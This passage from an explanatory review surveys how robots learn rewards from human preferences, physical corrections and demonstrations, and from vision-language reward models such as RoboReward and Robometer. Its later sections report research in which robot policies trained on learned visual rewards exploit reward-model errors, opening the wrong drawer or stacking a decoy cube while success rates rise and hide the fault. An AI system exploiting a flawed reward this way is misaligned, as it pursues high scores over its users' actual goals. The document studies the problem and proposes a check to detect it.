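Two further methods learn on physical robot arms while a person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. *OHP-RL* (2026) treats each intervention as a sign of what the person prefers. In one task, the robot should approach a bell from above and press it safely, but a reward for ringing the bell would not specify the approach. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also combines interventions with preferences, and its training time averaged 63.0 minutes, compared with 80.7 for an established method. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons to train a general reward model that evaluates robots from video.

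| Work | What the reward or policy learned from | Use of physical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Torne and colleagues | People's comparisons on named qualities | Four tasks |
| *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | Demonstrations and interventions | Five tasks |
| *OHP-RL* | Interventions | Three tasks |
| Tung and colleagues | People's comparisons of simulated paths | Demonstration of the learned rewards |
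| Hwang and colleagues | Automatic choices and reasons | None |
| Kharyal and colleagues | People's ratings and automatic ratings | None |

Physical robots can learn short tabletop tasks from human preferences, and the work by Torne and colleagues is good evidence that they can learn care and tidiness this way too. The evidence on whether a learned reward stays reliable comes from conditions much less like a real home. Tien and colleagues' experiments with a spinning arm, McKinney and colleagues' with retrained policies and Hwang and colleagues' with colour swaps were all done in simulation, and a program supplied the preferences in all three.

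## Learning from demonstrations and corrections when the robot lacks a needed feature

A person can guide a robot's arm through a task, or push the arm when it does something wrong, instead of comparing clips. The robot's features limit what it can learn this way. If someone wants a cup kept away from a laptop and the robot has no feature for that distance, no weighting of its existing features can express the preference.

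### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a description of the environment (its states, actions and transition rule) and a set of demonstrations. Its output is a reward function that explains why the person behaved that way. To get from one to the other, the algorithm needs a model of how people act on their preferences. A common one assumes that people choose better trajectories more often, but not always:

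P(ξ | w) = exp(β w·φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·φ(ξ′)).

The sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have chosen, and β measures how reliably they choose well. With only two trajectories, this is the Bradley-Terry model used for comparisons.

To find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, the algorithm can compare the demonstrated and predicted feature totals. If the demonstrated paths stay 30 cm from the laptop on average and the current weights predict 10 cm, it raises the weight on distance. It stops when the predicted averages match the demonstrated ones.

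Many rewards fit the same behaviour, even when the robot knows the person's policy perfectly. In the formula, β and w appear only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β changes nothing. Potential-based shaping also changes the reward without changing the best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that such differences are harmless under the common models of noisy choice if the model is exactly right, because every reward that fits the policy then ranks all policies in that environment the same way.

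### Learning from a push

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup too high above a table and a person pushes it down. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted. It then shifts its weights towards the features of that path:

new w = old w + α [φ(corrected path) − φ(planned path)],

where α sets the size of the step. Say the robot has one feature, the average height of the cup in centimetres, with a weight of 0, and α is 0.01. If the push lowers the average height from 40 cm to 25 cm, the new weight is 0.01 × (25 − 40) = −0.15. Height now costs points, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the movement. The person feels the arm change course and can stop pushing.

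Suppose the height was fine but the cup was tilted, and the person twists the gripper to straighten it. The robot has no feature for tilt. The twist happens to lift the arm by 5 cm, so the same rule changes the weight on height from 0 to +0.05. The robot then carries the cup higher and still tilts it. The person may then push the arm back down, which changes the weight again.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that tracking uncertainty does not solve this problem. A robot that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights still assumes that one of those sets is right. Inverse reward design has the same limitation when the true reward depends on a feature missing from the list.

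### Learning less when no feature explains the push

A push that makes little sense in terms of the robot's features is a sign that one is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a measurement. The robot calculates the weakest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push. Its estimate of β is

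β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)],

where u is the actual push, u\* is the weakest equivalent one, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the assumed cost of effort.

For an arm with seven joints, k = 7. With λ = 1, if the downward push has a squared strength of 100 and the weakest equivalent push has 90, β is 7/20 = 0.35. The twist also has a squared strength of 100, but a push of squared strength 10 would have lifted the arm by the same 5 cm. The twist's β is 7/180, or about 0.04, because most of the person's effort went into something the robot does not measure.

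To interpret these estimates, the researchers recorded corrections from 12 people and calculated β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's list. The robot can use these data to estimate the probability q that a known feature explains a new push, then multiply its usual update by q. If q is 0.1 for the twist, the weight on height rises by 0.005 instead of 0.05.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real seven-joint arm with 12 new participants, 10 of whom had a technical background. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, and each participant used both the standard update and the cautious one.

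When the feature was missing, the cautious robot's behaviour was significantly closer to the desired path (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the difference was not significant, so caution did not noticeably interfere with useful corrections. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. They did not rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which is reasonable because it only stops the robot from learning the wrong thing.

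The test for a missing feature can produce both false positives and false negatives. In a related experiment, 12 people demonstrated how to move a cup while keeping it away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. From one starting position, some of the paths also happened to stay clear of a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from such a path that the person cared about the laptop. Other paths passed close to the laptop, so the robot was less confident when it considered all 12 together.

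In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had a feature for this, but the best path under that feature dropped straight to the tabletop, while most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, the robot's features seemed to explain a single demonstration poorly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. They also expect detection to become harder as robots use richer reward functions, because some combination of weights will then fit almost any single push.

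### Teaching the missing feature

Once the robot detects that it lacks a feature, it can ask the person to teach it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced an input for this called a feature trace. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's gripper above the laptop and moves the gripper away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

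The new feature is a neural network that gives each state a number between 0 and 1. Earlier states in a trace should have higher values than later ones, so every pair of states provides a comparison, and the network learns from these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. The traces averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. Extra terms pull the starting points of all traces towards one value and the end points towards another. The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and applies the original correction again, which can now change that weight.

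The researchers compared learning from feature traces with inverse reinforcement learning that trained a neural-network reward on full demonstrations, using an expert teacher and a real arm. In three tasks, each with one unknown feature, feature traces led to rewards closer to the true one for every amount of data tested. Demonstrations cover only paths a person would want the robot to take, whereas a trace can start where the robot shouldn't go, such as directly above the laptop.

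Twelve people with technical backgrounds later taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to random ones. Rewards built on these features had lower errors than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, but an expert had supplied the corrections that set the weights. The researchers told participants which features to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature. An abstract concern such as comfort may be hard to demonstrate by moving an arm. The network learned poorly when given both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave it only the kind of data relevant to each feature.

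*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that have not been deployed yet. The person teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task to show how much each feature matters relative to the others.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A feature trace can itself be ambiguous. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the cup beside the laptop, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person move the laptop instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person edits the scene in extended reality until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain the edit.

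Ngui and colleagues' system, FERRET, learns a feature from movements of either the robot or the objects. One version, the relational model, takes hand-specified relations as input, such as the gripper's distance from each object and whether a cup is open. Two other versions use a graph of the scene and learn the relations themselves. They compared all three with the network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* in three simulated scenarios, running each test with five random seeds.

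| What the robot should learn | Training on movements of the robot | Training on edits to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All four models learned it | The relational model learned it well; the graph models avoided too wide an area |
| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model learned that only the laptop mattered | The relational model came close; the graph models avoided too wide an area |
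| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | The graph models came closest to ignoring the laptop with a closed cup | Not tested |

The second scenario is the best evidence for editing the scene, because more movements of the robot did not remove the ambiguity. The older network failed there with either kind of input. In the third scenario, the older network learned the same rule for open and closed cups because it had no information about the cup's state. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet studied which objects ordinary users would move or whether users would find this natural. The models also need a list of object types and attributes, so they still could not learn a preference about an unlisted attribute.

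### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person neglected it while demonstrating. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues look for such features by examining how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone always tilts a cup by 1 or 2 degrees but carries it past a laptop at distances of 10, 20, 35 and 50 cm, they were probably controlling the tilt and not the distance.

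A feature's variance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because features are measured on different scales, such as centimetres and degrees. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who control each feature and others who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. The robot uses these records to find the most probable set of neglected features. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork.

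The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests more demonstrations. It learns from them using a separate β for each feature, so the original demonstrations count mostly toward the features the person was controlling, and the new ones count mostly toward the features the person had neglected. In simulation, adding up to five targeted demonstrations to the original ten generally recovered the reward better than adding demonstrations about randomly chosen features.

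Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. In one condition the robot gave no guidance, in another it first showed the path it would currently take, and in the third it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. The table shows how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards among the test trajectories.

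| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change in reward | Mental and physical workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward on average, and its advantage was statistically significant. But the gain was only about 2% of the range, and it depended on the separate β values. With uniform weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used the separate weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature may therefore help mainly by telling the robot which feature the person is attending to, which justifies the separate weighting. The differences in workload and preference were not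 significant either.

The robot always named the correct feature in this study, and the researchers had told participants all four goals beforehand. In a home, the robot could name the wrong feature, or the person might never have thought about the right one.

### Wrong assumptions about what the person could have done

A demonstration is informative because of the alternatives the person passed up. In the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, those alternatives make up the sum in the denominator, and the robot usually has to guess them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. If a robot assumes the shopper saw both packs, it infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

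In the worst case, a person has to demonstrate a route across a grid with lava, and every route available to them is bad. They pick the one with slightly less lava. The robot wrongly assumes they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, which would make the chosen route the worst available. It concludes that the person wants long routes and lava, the opposite of what they want.

A simplified version shows how the arithmetic goes wrong. Suppose the person can cross either 5 or 6 squares of lava and chooses 5. The robot assigns equal prior probability to two possible weights for each square, −1 and +1, and β is 1.

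| Routes the robot assumes were available (squares of lava) | Probability of choosing 5 if w = −1 | Probability of choosing 5 if w = +1 | Posterior probability that w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 (correct) | 73.1% | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 1.3% | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | 1.3% | 26.4% | 4.7% |

With the correct alternatives, the robot leans towards the truth. With the wrong ones, it is almost certain that the person likes lava.

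Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the routes a person could take and the robot's list of them, with 24 cases of each. They measured regret, the true return lost compared with a robot that had the correct list. The median was 0 for every kind, so a wrong list often did no harm. But when the list included a better route the person could not take and left out some routes they could, regret averaged 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case. When the list still included the better route but also had every route the person could take, the average fell to 0.23.

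They suggest giving the robot a long list of alternatives, since this makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. That may not be enough. In the last row of the table, adding the route the person rejected makes the inference only slightly less wrong, because the list still contains two much better routes that were never available.

### How much a wrong model of people matters

People also don't always choose as the formula assumes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person on a grid who walks to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they considered both infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed the inference much more than the irrational behaviour itself did. A robot that knew the type of irrationality could sometimes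 learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

Better psychology can improve these models, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that no realistic model will be free of error. It therefore matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that small errors in a robot's assumptions can cause large errors in the reward it infers. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the robot's assumed discount factor or transition rule is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance at which the two are nearly unrelated.

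Potential-based shaping helps explain the result for discounting. Suppose the robot assumes γ = 0.99 and the person's true value is 0.98. Adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward doesn't change the behavior that the robot's model predicts, so the data cannot rule it out. Under the true discount factor, the added term would have to be 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to have no effect, so the reward at each step contains an extra 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ(s′) is 1,000, that is 10 points, as much as the delivery robot earned for a cup. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny error in γ can have a huge effect.

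By contrast, a wrong value of β does no harm in their analysis because it only rescales the weights. This assumes one β for all the data, so it does not apply to the separate values that Merker and colleagues use for different features.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct small biases that cause large errors, but these biases alter a person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen naturally. Under stronger assumptions, they prove that

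expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × D.

D is the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, and c measures how sharply choice probabilities depend on the weights. If D is 0.01 and c is 0.5, the bound is 0.04, so the typical distance between the inferred and true weights is at most 0.2, the square root of the bound. Halving D halves the bound. In simulated grids and a lunar landing game, including a test with human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

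The bound requires the data to identify a single best reward. It also requires choice probabilities to vary smoothly with the weights in a particular way, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where this second condition fails. Skalse and Abate object that the first condition rarely holds in practice. They also note that two sets of weights can be close in value and still rank policies in opposite orders.

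The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward over states and actions, and say that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. A robot with a few well-chosen features and varied demonstrations is closer to Hong and colleagues' conditions for stability, but a short list of features is more likely to omit one the robot needs.

### Preferences that a tidy room reveals

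A robot can also learn from what people did before it arrived. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that someone has been walking round it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the similar example of a robot inferring from a pristine carpet that it should keep off.

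Suppose a person who didn't care about the vase would break it on one trip in ten. The chance that it would still be intact after 50 trips is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a person who cares never breaks it and both attitudes are equally likely beforehand, an intact vase raises the probability that the person cares to about 99.5%. Dust on the vase is much weaker evidence of what the person wants, because it settles without anyone's effort.

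The method of Shah and colleagues does this for whole reward functions. For each possible set of weights w, it adds up the probabilities of all the past trajectories that could have led to the room as the robot finds it:

P(room | w) = Σ P(past trajectory ending in this room | w).

It then chooses the weights that make the state of the room most probable. These weights define a second reward, which the robot adds to the written one.

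Shah and colleagues tested their method in small grid worlds where the written reward left something out. They compared it with the written reward alone and with two penalties for side effects. One penalised any change in the features, and the other, relative reachability, penalised the loss of options.

| Task | Written reward alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the room |
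|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a door without breaking a vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Reach a door without breaking a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples, with no written reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Reach a door and keep the train supplied with batteries | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's usual route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

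A basket with apples in it suggests that someone wants apples picked, and a used battery in a running train suggests that using batteries is acceptable. A general penalty for side effects doesn't take this evidence into account, so it discourages the robot from picking apples or using batteries.

The inference fails for the distant vase, as the earlier arithmetic suggests. If a careless person would break the vase on only one trip in 10,000, it would survive 50 trips 99.5% of the time, so finding it intact is almost no evidence that the person took care to avoid it. The robot's own route may pass much closer to the vase. A general penalty is safer in this case, and a cautious designer might use both methods.

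The inferred reward can also conflict with the written one. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that a messy room gives the robot no reason to value tidiness, even if its owner has just asked it to clean. They would prefer the robot to ask its owner about such conflicts, but in their experiments they add the two rewards, using a weight they tuned.

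The original method also needs a list of features and an exact model of how the world works. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with neural networks that learn to represent states and to simulate a person's actions backwards in time. In simulated robot tasks, their algorithm reproduced a specific skill from a single state sampled from a policy that already performed that skill well. A lived-in kitchen is harder to interpret because several people with different habits may have left it that way.

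## Vision-language models as the reward

Comparisons, corrections and demonstrations take people's time, often for every new task. A vision-language model may be able to score the robot instead. It takes camera frames of the robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and returns a number for how well the robot did. The methods in this section use that score directly as the reward, whereas some methods that write rewards automatically use such a model to judge the resulting policies.

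### From camera frames to a number

Vision-language models normally produce text, so the simplest approach is to ask for a score from 1 to 5. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them, gives a finer score. If the model gives 4 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, the average is 4.3. With a method called TOPReward, developers ask the model whether the robot completed the task and use the log-probability of the answer "true" as the score. Developers can also add new outputs to a model and train them to estimate progress directly.

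Laboratories want such rewards mainly because attempts by physical robots are hard to score. A simulator tracks exactly how far a drawer is open, but an ordinary kitchen drawer has no sensor. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) explain in *RoboReward* that reinforcement learning on real robots has relied either on people who label each attempt or on brittle handwritten rewards that take extensive trial and error to tune. At ten seconds per attempt, a person would need 14 hours to label a training run of 5,040 attempts.

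### RoboReward

RoboReward scores a video of a whole attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, a 3 means the robot made good progress but missed a major requirement, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement of the task. The scale doesn't account for harm to things the instruction doesn't mention, so a robot that opens the right drawer but breaks a glass on the way could still deserve a 5.

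Most available robot videos show successful demonstrations, which teach a model little about failure. Lee and colleagues started with Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, and turned some of the successes into failures by changing the instruction or ending the video before the robot had finished. With a changed instruction, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and no success on "clean the pot on the stove". A second dataset, RoboArena, supplied real failures that people had scored.

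This produced 45,072 training examples, which the researchers used to fine-tune the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba.

On 2,831 test videos whose scores a person had checked, the larger version was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini came close at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, was off by 0.906. The general models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Without the artificial failures, the smaller version's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

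Lee and colleagues then used the scores to train a physical arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded at either.

| Reward used in training | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| A person's verdict | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the gap between RoboReward and the human verdict is uncertain, but the improvement over the starting policy is clear. Gemini made mistakes that any person would notice. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still in the air above the towel.

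In simulation, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers concluded that accuracy on a fixed set of videos helps predict how well a reward will train a robot. This result is more hopeful than Tien and colleagues' result with simulated arms, where reward models with over 90% accuracy produced policies that mostly failed.

### Robometer

RoboReward gives one score per attempt, while Robometer estimates at every frame how much of the task the robot has completed and how likely it is to have succeeded. According to *Robometer*, the model's training data contained more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts.

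For a successful demonstration, the progress label is the fraction of the video that has passed, so the fourth of eight frames gets 0.5. A failed attempt has no such label, because the robot may nearly finish and then drop the object. Robometer therefore also learns from pairs of videos, which nobody has to label by hand. It is trained to rank a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, a video that matches the instruction above a video of another task, and a video running forwards above one that partly runs backwards.

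In tests on unfamiliar scenes, Robometer ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task more accurately than two versions of RoboReward. Robometer's Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.64, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the RoboReward models. If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

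On a physical arm, at most 45 minutes of training with Robometer raised a general-purpose policy's success from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task. With RoboReward, success reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

*Robometer* attributes much of this gap to RoboReward often giving its maximum score to behaviour unrelated to the instruction, such as picking up the wrong object. Its scores also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so these mistakes ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. RoboReward's instructions for checking labels list handling the wrong object as an example of behaviour that should score 1, so the model had not reliably learned its own scale.

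Robometer is now easy to obtain, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes how to use it in the company's open robotics library. The documentation notes that the model has no access to contact forces or object positions. Robometer can therefore evaluate only what the camera shows. People had the same limitation when a gripper fooled them by blocking the camera's view of an object.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

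Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that Robometer also rewards actions on the wrong object, and that a rising success rate can hide this. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. They counted a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

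The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of it with different rewards, including, as a control, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
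|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with the true measurement as the reward increased success, and the change in wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. Training with any of the three learned rewards increased both success and wrong-drawer failures. With Robometer, success rose from 17% to 27%, so an engineer who tracked only success would conclude that the training had worked.

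Runs that used Robometer as the reward and runs that used the true measurement differed by 9.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 13.0. The runs had the same task, starting policy and learning algorithm, so the reward is the likely cause. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results.

Robometer's published recipe rewards the robot for progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment by Luo and colleagues, the estimate crossed that threshold in 89% of failures where the robot opened the wrong drawer, compared with 73% of successes. It also crossed earlier in those failures, after 236 of 300 steps on average, compared with 295 in successes. The recipe therefore rewarded the robot for opening the wrong drawer and penalized it for fewer steps than when it succeeded.

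The researchers also ran the policies, without further training, on a physical Franka arm with a matching cabinet, making 120 attempts per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of attempts and succeeded in 10.8%. After training with Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose to 24.2% and success to 17.5%, so the robot opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. After training with the true measurement, wrong-drawer failures were at 10.0% and success at 20.0%. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is 4.2 to 25.0 percentage points, so an increase is well supported, but its size is uncertain.

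### How one accuracy figure hides the fault

A common test of a reward model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 for separating successes from all failures. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than guessing.

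The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures and 352 were other failures, mostly attempts that made little progress. Successes were easy to tell from the other failures, with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is therefore

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, making the first term zero, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. In a second study, which started from a different policy, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (AUROC 0.372), but its overall AUROC was 0.813.

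To find out whether Robometer took account of which drawer the instruction named, Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with other instructions.

| Instruction | Average score, middle drawer opened | Average score, upper drawer opened instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer clearly distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it scored videos in which the robot opened the middle one higher. RoboReward made the same mistake.

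Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction. But a video from another task usually shows a different action or a different room, so a model can reject it without identifying which object the instruction refers to. The researchers recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the same scene.

### Why training increases both outcomes

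Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly below successes, so it may seem odd that training made them more common. A short derivation explains it. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀(τ) is the probability that the starting policy produces trajectory τ, and π(τ) is the same probability for the trained policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over the trained policy's trajectories. Optimisation is weak when β is large, because a heavy penalty on every change keeps the policy close to where it started.

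At the optimum, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another cannot improve the total. The quantity r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must therefore be the same for every trajectory, which gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β).

Training multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(r(τ)/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. If an outcome has an initial share p₀, an average reward r̄_c and the average reward over all trajectories is r̄, its new share is approximately

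p ≈ p₀ [1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β].

An outcome therefore grows if its average reward is above the overall average. It does not have to beat success.

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 overall. Given the share of each outcome, these figures imply that other failures averaged about 0.18. The last column of the table uses β = 2 as an example.

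| Outcome | Initial share | Average reward | Difference from 0.32 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64.0% |

After training, both successes and wrong-drawer failures replaced attempts that had achieved little. In the second study, the researchers compared the same test scenes before and after training. Across five runs, 302 of these earlier failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures.

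The formula only approximates the main experiments, because their learning algorithm limits the size of each update instead of applying this exact penalty, and because training can produce new behaviour. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's attempts to match the gain in reward, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Across all eight Robometer runs, success actually rose by 10.0 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.2.

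Under strong optimisation, where β is small, the highest-scoring attempts matter most. In the second study, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. In a restricted version of the training, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random noise, and training concentrated on such attempts. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. An engineer would notice that something was wrong, but weaker optimisation can be more misleading even when it does less damage, because success rises.

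### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues tested the explanation on a second simulated task, in which a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or nearly the same red, stood nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour. When the researchers swapped the red and near-red cubes, it picked from each position about as often as before.

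This changes which outcomes a wrong stack can replace. On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other outcome. On the stacking task, if a policy chooses one position more often, it stacks the decoy more and the target less, or the reverse. The relevant comparison is therefore between the average rewards for stacking the decoy and for stacking the target.

Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the robot had taken the cube from the second position, whichever of the two reddish cubes it was. The researchers predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common only if a near-red decoy was always in that position.

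| Placement | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Prediction | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.73 | 0.52 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | 0.67 near-red, 0.17 blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

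All three predictions were correct. In the third placement, the policy learned one preference for position across both decoys, and the low scores for blue stacks shifted it towards the target. In the two placements without an increase, success reached 88% and 84%. When the researchers used true success as the reward in the first placement, wrong stacks disappeared, so the task itself did not cause the error.

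These are much stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. They also show that applying the rule takes judgement. In the second placement, the decoy's average of 0.52 was well above the overall average of 0.34, so anyone using the comparison from the drawer task would have predicted more wrong stacks. Wrong stacks instead fell to zero.

### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test of a visual reward for a particular starting policy.

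1. Run the starting policy on a set of test scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average for the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was right in all nine studies of the main training method, and the researchers had made seven of the nine predictions before training. The nine studies are not independent, though, since they cover only two tasks and several share a starting policy.

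On a physical robot, people can label the attempts from video. On the real Franka arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its attempts, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

Someone still has to decide which failures to label. The researchers checked for wrong-drawer errors because they had thought of that possibility. If the policy had also been scratching the cabinet, this check would have missed it.

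### Putting the other objects back

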